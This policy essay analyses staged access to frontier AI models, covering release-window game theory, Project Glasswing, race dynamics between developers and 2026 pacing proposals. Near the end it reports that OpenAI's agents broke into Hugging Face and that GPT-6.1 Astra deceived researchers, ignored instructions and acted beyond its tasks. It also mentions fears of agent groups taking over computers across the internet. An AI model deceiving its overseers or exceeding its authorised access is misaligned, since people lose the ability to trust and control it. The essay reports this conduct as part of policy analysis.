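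The laboratory's payoff is the defender's result minus a cost for every week it keeps the model from the attacker. Landolt and colleagues set this cost at 0.05 units, and the best window for Mythos Preview is then 24 rounds, or 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, this window improves the defender's result by 3.48 units, costs 1.2 units in delay and lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. (These two frequencies happen to match the ones for the shared models, but they measure a different comparison.)

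The length of the window depends heavily on the assumptions. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. The calculation becomes too large beyond three flaws, but a real software company may have hundreds. The penalty for delay is also an assumption, which the researchers picked from a range where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. They say the game identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

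The preference for some window is more robust than the estimate of how many weeks it should last. When the researchers varied the panel's estimates at random, a window was best in 95% of cases for Mythos Preview and in 80% for the smaller step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. But every case kept two assumptions that favour a window: the attacker can't steal the model or find a substitute before the window closes, and a single defender protects everyone, so no clinic is left outside the programme. The researchers also assumed that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which makes defence look easier than it is, and that the attacker ignores its own costs, which makes attacks look more frequent.

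In the game, how fast the model writes and tests patches affects attacks more than anything else the model does. But releasing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. With two flaws, this route's share of attacks peaked at 54%, but it disappeared if all users installed patches within about two weeks. Defenders should therefore spend part of the window making installation faster.

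### Whether defenders finish in time

Commey drops the assumption that attackers have to wait for the release. In his model, a window succeeds if the selected defenders have protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. The probability of this is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

Defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the window lasts τ years. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders finish first if the window never closes. The second part is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

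| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Length of window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | 3 months | 42% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 168 days | 58% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 1 year | 70% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | No limit | 72% |
| 2.4 months (μ = 5) | 12.6 months | 3 months | 65% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ = 4) | 1 year | 11% |

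Extending the window beyond a year adds almost nothing to the success rate, because one side has usually finished by then. Making defenders twice as fast raises the success rate of a three-month window from 42% to 65%, while doubling the window to six months raises it only to 60%. In the last row, the window succeeds about one time in ten, and even an unlimited one would succeed only 11% of the time.

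The formula uses illustrative rates, as Commey's other calculations do. It covers only one typical defender and leaves out leaks from the selected group. In his full comparison of policies, the best window under the baseline assumptions lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum he allowed, and he warns against treating that as a recommendation. Since the two models give best windows of 12 weeks, 24 weeks and 1.72 years, a developer can't use either model to set a date. It would do better to measure how long its partners need to install a fix and estimate how soon attackers will have a substitute.

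### Project Glasswing

The most prominent defender-first window so far began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which Anthropic said would give defenders a "head start" with Claude Mythos Preview. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. According to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’*, Anthropic expected partners to search their own code, test finished programs and try to break into their own systems.

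The public, technology firms in China and Russia, and most independent security researchers did not get access to the model, and European banks did not get it at first. These groups could benefit only indirectly, by installing the partners' patches or using Anthropic's published lessons.

The clearest evidence of protection comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6, according to Landolt and colleagues. Fixing a browser flaw protects everyone who installs the update, including people outside the programme.

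The overall results are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That works out to roughly 1,500 a week. The paper said progress now depended on how quickly people could check, disclose and patch the flaws. If the partners could fix only 1,000 a week, the backlog would grow by 500 a week, and a longer window would not help until they found fewer flaws or fixed them faster. A growing list of unfixed flaws is also dangerous because an attacker might steal it.

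Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June, after several weeks of work with its partners, maintainers of open-source software and the US government. This gave more defenders access without opening the model to everyone. A government order then interrupted access to the company's newest models, although some partners kept access to the older preview.

By November, Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version of the same model, only to vetted teams. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the defenders' window ends when attackers get the same model. Glasswing has not ended that way, and vetted access may continue as long as the safeguards on the public version keep working.

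Substitute models may end defenders' advantage sooner. In April, Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's testing for dangerous abilities, said defenders had to prepare for such capabilities to be widely available "in 6, 12, 24 months", according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. If these were attackers' average waiting times, a one-year window would succeed 55%, 69% or 79% of the time, respectively, under Commey's baseline assumptions about defenders. The open-weight GLM-5.3 has already come close to Mythos in one test, though it did poorly on longer attacks.

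Guerreiro and colleagues see Glasswing as an example of the limited testing that their theory predicts. The March 2025 version of their paper already contained the two-stage policy, so they did not fit the theory to the event. But Anthropic presented the programme mainly as a way to protect software, and chose organisations with good reason to behave well. The programme is therefore better evidence about how fast companies fix flaws than about what would happen if criminals had the AI model.

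Some commentators were sceptical of the programme's motives. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* points out that once their free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes). Scarcity can support a high price, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to restrict the model. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to check whether the restriction is still needed. It doesn't show that the danger was invented, and Mozilla's results suggest that the capability was real.

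### Other ways to divide a release

The same article compares Glasswing with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and described as too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI published the smallest version that month, a medium one in May, and larger ones in August and November. Commey counts 264 days from the announcement to the release of the largest version's weights. Nobody could withdraw a version once it was published, but each was somewhat more capable than the last, and OpenAI could look for misuse before releasing the next.

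If a developer delays a model because it sees a 5% chance of serious harm, the model will turn out to be harmless 95% of the time, and the delay may still have been sensible. Hindustan Times says the eventual release turned the warning into marketing folklore, which is too harsh as a judgement of the decision. The decision should be judged by whether the benefits lost in those nine months were small compared with the harm the pauses could have prevented.

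Moonshot released Kimi K3 in two stages, offering it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and publishing the weights on 27 July. Eleven days may be enough to notice faults and simple jailbreaks, but it is too short for much defensive work. With Commey's baseline rates, a window of that length would succeed only 7% of the time, even if access were limited to selected defenders. But attackers could also use the hosted service from the first day, so defenders had no head start. The hardware needed to run the weights probably delayed some people for longer than eleven days, but it delayed poorly funded defenders as well as poorly funded attackers.

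OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra by task. It started with selected organisations in September 2026 and planned to add paying customers within days, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it would expand access and relax those limits through a separate programme. Most users therefore don't have to wait for defenders to finish their work, and OpenAI can tighten the limits again if they fail. This approach depends on safeguards that can distinguish attackers from incident responders. Other providers' safeguards failed to do so after the break-in at Hugging Face.

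### When to widen, hold or withdraw access

Before each stage begins, the developer should write down what would change its mind, because by the end of the stage it will have customers waiting and money at stake. Commey suggests tying a window to tested patches, protected systems, coverage of open-source software and help for organisations that could not otherwise install fixes. The table below adds evidence about misuse, substitutes and the model itself.

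| What to watch | Widen | Hold | Narrow or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Most exposed organisations have installed the important fixes | Installations are rising but incomplete | A partner has leaked unfixed flaws |
| Misuse | Monitoring covers enough use and finds little harm | There has been too little use to judge | Users get past safeguards faster than the provider can respond |
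| Substitutes | Attackers have an equal model, but excluded defenders don't | Attackers have no equal model and defenders are still making progress | A substitute alone is not a reason to withdraw |
| The model | Tests of the current version match expectations | Results conflict | Tests reveal a dangerous ability that the safeguards do not cover |

Each entry needs a number and a date. For example, a developer might decide to widen hosted access once 80% of hospitals in a sample have installed the critical fixes and the provider has gone 30 days without an unexplained serious incident. The right numbers depend on the harm, but an outsider should be able to tell whether the developer has reached them. Commey also lists events that should reopen the decision early: new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed the safeguards, and a failure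 to install promised protections.

A developer should take particular care when a substitute for its model appears. If a hostile state gets an equally capable model, the developer should quickly admit more defenders to the access programme, but opening the model to the public is a separate decision.

Publishing a model's weights requires stronger evidence than widening hosted access does. That evidence includes tests of an altered copy of the model, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. If the evidence is still unclear on the planned date, the safer default is to continue hosted access and set another date.

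Withdrawing access can also do harm, since a defender may lose the model halfway through a repair. If the problem is one partner's conduct, the provider can suspend only that partner. If it has to shut down the whole model, it should keep emergency access open for defenders where the fault allows.

### Signs that a window protects nobody

Discovering ten thousand flaws makes nobody safer until someone installs the fixes, so a developer that counts only discoveries may be measuring the wrong thing. If the number of flaws found keeps rising and the number of fixes installed does not, the developer should put money and staff into patching before it extends the period of restricted access.

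The partners may also be the organisations that need the least help. Suppose their fixes reach 30% of the systems that attackers could target, and the early-access window has a 70% chance of protecting those systems. On average, it protects only 21% of all the systems at risk. Adding a software supplier used by thousands of clinics could then do more good than giving the existing partners another six months.

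Repeated extensions are another warning sign, especially if the developer can't say what defenders will do with the extra time. Commey points out that restricted access protects a provider's revenue whether or not it improves security. But the laboratory Landolt and colleagues describe bears the cost of delay itself, so it may choose a window that is too short for society.

Staged access may no longer give defenders an advantage if attackers are using stolen accounts or an open model performs just as well on the relevant task. If defenders need two years and attackers need three months, changing the date when restricted access ends will not give defenders enough time.

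Commey argues that without records of coverage and installed fixes, nobody can tell a head start from privileged access that never led to protection. A simple audit would pick 20 serious flaws at random from the first month of an early-access window. It would then check how many of the fixes are now running at several clinics that had no access to the model.

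## Deciding under pressure from competing developers

A developer that spends six months on staged access may lose customers to a rival that spends two weeks. If the rival's model is about as good, attackers may also get similar capabilities before the six months are over. Every developer therefore has a reason to cut its tests short. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the leading companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which all of them would do better by holding back together, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do.

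### A model of racing developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far teams would cut safety precautions in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

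A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the equilibrium safety level for *n* teams is μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, it is 0.4. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.005. A win is worth 0.4, so the team would gain 0.002. But it already wins one time in five, and each of those wins would be worth 0.01 less because it would be less safe, so the team would also lose 0.002. The two effects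 cancel out, so the team has no reason to change its safety level. At a safety level of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%.

Every team would prefer that they all choose complete safety, which would give each an expected payoff of 0.2, compared with 0.08 in the equilibrium. But if the others were completely safe, any one team could gain by cutting its own precautions a little.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2:

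| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making a win unsafe. Knowing how capable the teams are also adds danger, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows the runner-up is close cuts safety to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a lead of 0.3 with an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of only 0.3.

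Adding teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than precautions. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or *e* for real companies. The model also has a single prize, and each team moves only once. In practice, several developers can sell similar AI models at the same time, and a provider can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous. Only the pressure to give up testing time for speed carries over to access decisions.

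### What later models change

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that a team that skips precautions may suffer its own setback and lose its gains. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each wins half the time and expects 50. If one skips precautions, it is sure to finish first but has a probability *p* of ruining its own product, so it expects 100(1 − *p*). Skipping precautions therefore has the higher expected value only if *p* is below 50%. Losses that fall on the careless developer itself, such as lawsuits or departing customers, weaken the incentive to skip precautions.

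*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the opposite case, in which everyone shares the catastrophe. Suppose going first is worth 100 to a developer, going second is worth 20, and the expected loss is *D* whoever goes first. The developer compares 100 − *D* with 20 − *D*. The difference is 80 whatever the value of *D*, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. But this is true only if the rival is certain to go ahead and its release would be just as dangerous. If holding back reduced the expected loss by more than 80, the developer would hold back.

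*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which holding back can reduce the danger. Two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. They can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. In this model, hidden capabilities also make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of capabilities adds danger, but the teams in that study move once and cannot make agreements. Firms that want to keep an agreement need to see whether the other side is keeping it, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust this requires.

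*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The result shows a tendency that companies would have to guard against, but it can't show how strong that tendency is in a company, because the participants had no board or safety team.

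### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers together may release too much even without competitive pressure. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the problem arises even if all of them care only about the common good. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts whenever its most optimistic member thinks it should.

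Suppose five developers have the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. If at least three developers had to agree before any release, the chance of a mistaken release would be 0.9%.

These figures assume the developers make their mistakes independently, but they may all rely on the same benchmark or outside tester. Suppose a shared test has a 5% chance of missing the danger and misleading all five, and each developer makes enough separate mistakes to keep its total error rate at 10%.

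| How errors arise | At least one developer releases | At least three wrongly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half from a shared test | 27.5% | 5.1% |
| Entirely from a shared test | 10% | 10% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, because fewer separate mistakes can set off a release. But they also remove most of the protection that a vote offers. Five developers that want to check one another therefore need to run different tests.

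A vote can also block a model that should be released. Suppose a model would do more good than harm, and each of five developers independently has a 40% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. A rule requiring three to agree would block it 32% of the time. If any one developer could release it, it would be blocked only when all five were wrong, about 1% of the time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes a related objection, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. Many useful discoveries came from people who went ahead without general approval. That record is less reassuring about published weights, which nobody can recall, than about ideas that people could argue over and abandon.

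A developer can correct for the unilateralist's curse without a vote. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it with the winner's curse, in which an auction's winner has often paid too much because everyone else valued the item less. Bidders who know this bid lower, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is much weaker for people who make a similar adjustment.

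For example, suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is dangerous, and each of five developers, including this one, independently judges correctly 90% of the time. If this developer judges the model safe and the other four judge it dangerous, the odds are 729 to 1 that the four are right. If the four instead relied on one test, their agreement would count as a single opinion and the odds would still be even. The developer also has to know that the others rejected the release, because they may have stayed out of the market for lack of such a model or because they saw no profit in one.

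### "Others will release it anyway"

Developers often defend a release by saying that someone else will soon make the same thing available. A decision-maker can check this claim by asking which rival will release what, when, and with which safeguards.

A rival's model matters to the access decision only if it provides the same dangerous ability, so AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind is relevant only to cyber tasks. The form of access also matters, because a hosted model with working filters does not give an attacker what open weights would.

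The harm a developer can prevent by holding back depends on when a rival is expected to release a similar model. In the earlier example of a model that finds software flaws, publishing the weights does 900 units of harm over a year if the model is dangerous, or 75 a month. If a rival is certain to publish equally dangerous weights after four months, holding back prevents only 300 units of harm. If the model is harmless, society loses about 33 units of benefit instead of 100, because users can have the rival's model after four months. Both the harm prevented and the benefit lost fall by two thirds, so the decision matters less, but the developer should still publish only if the probability of danger is below 10%.

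The developer, however, may permanently lose customers who leave for a rival. The rival gains most of what the developer loses, so the developer should not count this loss as harm to society.

Restraint prevents more harm if defenders use the interval to patch. Suppose four months of patching reduces later harm from 75 units a month to 50. Restraint then prevents another 200 units over the remaining eight months, bringing the total to 500. If the rival will publish in a week, or nobody is fixing anything, the interval achieves little.

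Rivals' plans are also uncertain. If there is a 60% chance that the rival publishes after four months and a 40% chance that it publishes nothing that year, holding back prevents 540 units on average without any patching. People who say that others will release a model anyway often mean that others probably will. In this example, treating the rival's release after four months as certain would underestimate the benefit of holding back by 240 units.

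A developer's release may also lead rivals to release sooner. They may train on the model's outputs, learn from it that an ability is possible, or cut their own testing to keep customers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more broadly that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not be in a developer's own interest. Suppose a developer offers a well-guarded hosted model that causes 10 units of harm a month, and this leads a rival to publish unguarded weights in the fourth month instead of the seventh. The developer's model causes 40 units of harm in the first four months, but the rival's publishing three months early adds another 225.

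People also make this argument about countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a pause in AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he says the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of the lead over China. The argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a delay of a few weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the US has other ways to slow China down, and that the objection seems to assume China would not join the pause.

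### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some developers' safety policies take the behaviour of rivals into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

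Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

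A competitor's release, which outsiders can see, triggers OpenAI's clause. Anthropic's condition depends on the size of its lead, which is harder to measure and which a company that wants to continue has reason to underestimate. But OpenAI's clause can weaken the safeguards on models already in use, while Anthropic's condition is about whether the company stops development.

The case for such clauses is that a safeguard protects nobody if attackers just go to another developer. In an invented example, five developers each face 1,000 attempts at misuse and block 95% of them, so 250 attempts succeed. One developer then weakens its safeguards and blocks only 60%. If no attackers switch developers, 600 attempts succeed when the other four keep their safeguards and 2,000 succeed when they match the weakest, a difference of 1,400. If every attacker switches to the weakest developer, 2,000 attempts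 succeed whether or not the other four keep their safeguards. If half of the other four's attackers switch, keeping the safeguards still prevents 700 successful attempts.

The clause is therefore justified only to the extent that attackers switch providers, and a developer that wants to use it should have to show that they have. The developer also has to consider accidents, which may increase when safeguards are weaker even if no attacker switches.

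Supporters also say a careful developer loses influence if it falls behind. Amodei argues that competition can be a "Race to the Top", where good practices spread because job candidates and customers prefer companies that follow them. He says the effect is stronger when the careful company leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the field. Critics reply that conditional promises can be empty. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and that one rival never would.

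The most serious objection to a clause that permits matching rivals is that it can start the ratchet Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team lowers its safety slightly in response to the others. A safer clause would make a rival's release a reason to review the safeguards, without lowering them automatically.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*,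 2026). OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and called for slower progress straight away. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the break-in showed how badly a group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

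- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

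Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the aim and said his company would also admit evaluators. He also said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). According to Outlook India, Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would limit access but not development, so it would protect people from misuse by customers but not from accidents inside a company, such as the one at OpenAI.

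Others opposed a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied a slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's delay of its own model. His view leaves each company to judge when to wait, which works only if the most optimistic company is usually right. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

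OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gangwar (2026) summarises in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI scrapped the release, saying the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done.

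OpenAI therefore held back a finished product in a close race, which the simplest race models would not predict. But a model that ignores its users' instructions is also a bad product, so the company had commercial reasons to wait. This makes the decision weaker evidence of what a company would do with a model that customers liked and that harmed only outsiders.

### What developers had kept to by December

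OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers had waited 17 to 47 days longer for an update than they would have under the planned October launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access was a specific change, and more useful than the pause alone. Bloomberg cites OpenAI's claims about better spreadsheets and lower costs, but no outside test of whether the new model stays within its instructions.

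The promise about evaluators was only partly kept. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them, but thezvi finds that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access an employee would have, partly to protect intellectual property. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large may compromise Accenture's independence by making it reluctant to embarrass Anthropic.

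On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

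Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, so Anthropic is the only source for both dates. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The company therefore probably did postpone something, but the disclosure does not show how long the delay was or what it achieved. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

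The company also promised that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise hopelessly small. He supposes that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of full self-improvement and the level of capability he fears. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total, while the legal minimum Amodei wants would add 12 to 18 months.

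OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on 22 November that developers across the industry agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can monitor and understand their models better. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he gave neither a first limit nor a date, so no one can yet judge whether a developer is complying. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea eight days later. They argued that common standards would stop careful developers from losing out, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

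Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google DeepMind's chief executive had supported Amodei's September proposal. The proposal set no limit that Google could have broken, so the releases don't contradict that support.

### Commitments that can survive competition

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for developers to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They can pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, let a shared auditor's findings trigger a pause for all of them, or be legally required to pause. The later options are harder to evade but take longer to set up. The same approach could stop developers from widening access after a failed test.

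Competition law is the main obstacle to a private pacing agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such an agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, may prohibit. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. The American Conservative objects on political grounds that pacing would create a cartel and impose costs only large companies could afford.

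The objection is a good reason not to let the leading developers set the pace by themselves, but it does not count against a safety rule that a public authority sets after hearing from smaller firms and applies only above a stated level of danger. Until such a rule exists, a developer can make commitments on its own and share safety findings through an independent auditor. It should keep prices, customers and launch plans out of those exchanges, and ask the government for legal protection before agreeing with competitors on any delay.

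If a developer makes a stricter limit conditional on its rivals accepting it too, no single rival should be able to block it. Suppose the developer has four rivals, and each has an independent 70% chance of accepting the limit under a government scheme. The limit would take effect only 24% of the time if all four had to accept, but 65% of the time if three were enough. The developer can keep a basic set of safeguards in force whatever its rivals do.

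Outsiders also need a way to check the commitment. Before announcing a delay, a developer could give its evaluators the original schedule, then let them inspect computing records to confirm when training began. The evaluators could use the same records to check a 14-day rule if the developer had defined in advance which research counts as safety work. Developers that share an auditor should add a second one that uses different methods, so a single mistake is less likely to mislead them all.

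A time limit makes restraint easier to accept, because a company knows the most it can lose. For example, a developer might promise not to widen access for 60 days if an evaluator finds that its model can break into a typical hospital network without help. The developer could end the delay early if the evaluator confirmed a fix, or extend it once by 30 days if it published its reasons. If a rival released an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the evaluator would have a week to report whether attackers were switching to the rival's model and whether defenders needed access sooner. The promise could last a year and come up for renewal before the next major model, so that the developer decides before an upcoming launch gives it a reason to drop the promise.

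## Settling who decides, and keeping the decision open to review

A developer that promises to hold back a model usually also decides when to release it, and it earns more from some decisions than from others. Governments that overrule developers have interests of their own. So it matters who makes an access decision, who can stop it, and what would make the decision-maker reconsider.

### How a developer's ranking differs from society's

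Commey describes a developer's payoff from an option as its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm the developer bears. Society's total includes all the harm and also benefits the developer can't charge for.

The two hypothetical developers below each bear 10% of the harm they cause. One sells subscriptions, and the other wants its model to become an industry standard.

| Developer | Option | Profit | Benefit to others | Harm | Society's total | Developer's payoff |
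|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells subscriptions | Hosted access | 40 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 39 |
| Sells subscriptions | Open weights | 10 | 80 | 20 | 70 | 8 |
| Wants to set a standard | Hosted access | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 19 |
| Wants to set a standard | Open weights | 40 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 34 |

The subscription seller keeps its model hosted and the other developer publishes its weights, although in each case society would gain 20 units more from the opposite choice.

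Making developers pay for more of the harm would correct only one of these errors. The developer that wants to set a standard would switch to hosted access if it bore more than 40% of the harm. The subscription seller would have even more reason to restrict its model, because open weights do more harm. But a public body could pay the seller slightly more than 31 units to publish the weights, and everyone else would still be almost 20 units better off.

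Commey gives reasons to expect both errors in practice. Besides protecting revenue, restricted access gives a developer usage data and control over products built on the model. Open release can attract users or undercut a competitor's product while other people bear the harm from misuse. Meta, for example, acknowledges that it benefits when many people use its open Llama models. A developer's preference for either option is therefore weak evidence of what is best for society.

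Customers can make the same mistake. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that may suffer a breach because they adopt AI. If a breach has probability *p* and would cost the firm *L*, the firm's expected loss is *pL*, but society's is (1 + *e*)*pL*, where *e* is the loss to outsiders for each unit the firm loses. Suppose a breach has a 2% chance of happening and would cost a hospital's software supplier $1 million and the hospital's patients another $3 million. The supplier's expected loss is $20,000, while the total is $80,000. If the model saves the supplier $50,000, the supplier will adopt it even though the total expected loss is larger than the saving.

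### Checks inside the company

A company can require two approvals for each release, one from the product team and one from a safety team that does not report to the head of product. Suppose each team wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, both will approve only 4%. If the safety team just reads the product team's summary, the figure may stay close to 20%. Requiring both approvals also blocks more harmless models. If each team independently rejects 10% of them, 19% will be blocked.

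Boards can reserve the right to stop a launch, but legal authority may not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave. This suggests that a board also needs support from staff and investors, although the dispute was not about a particular release.

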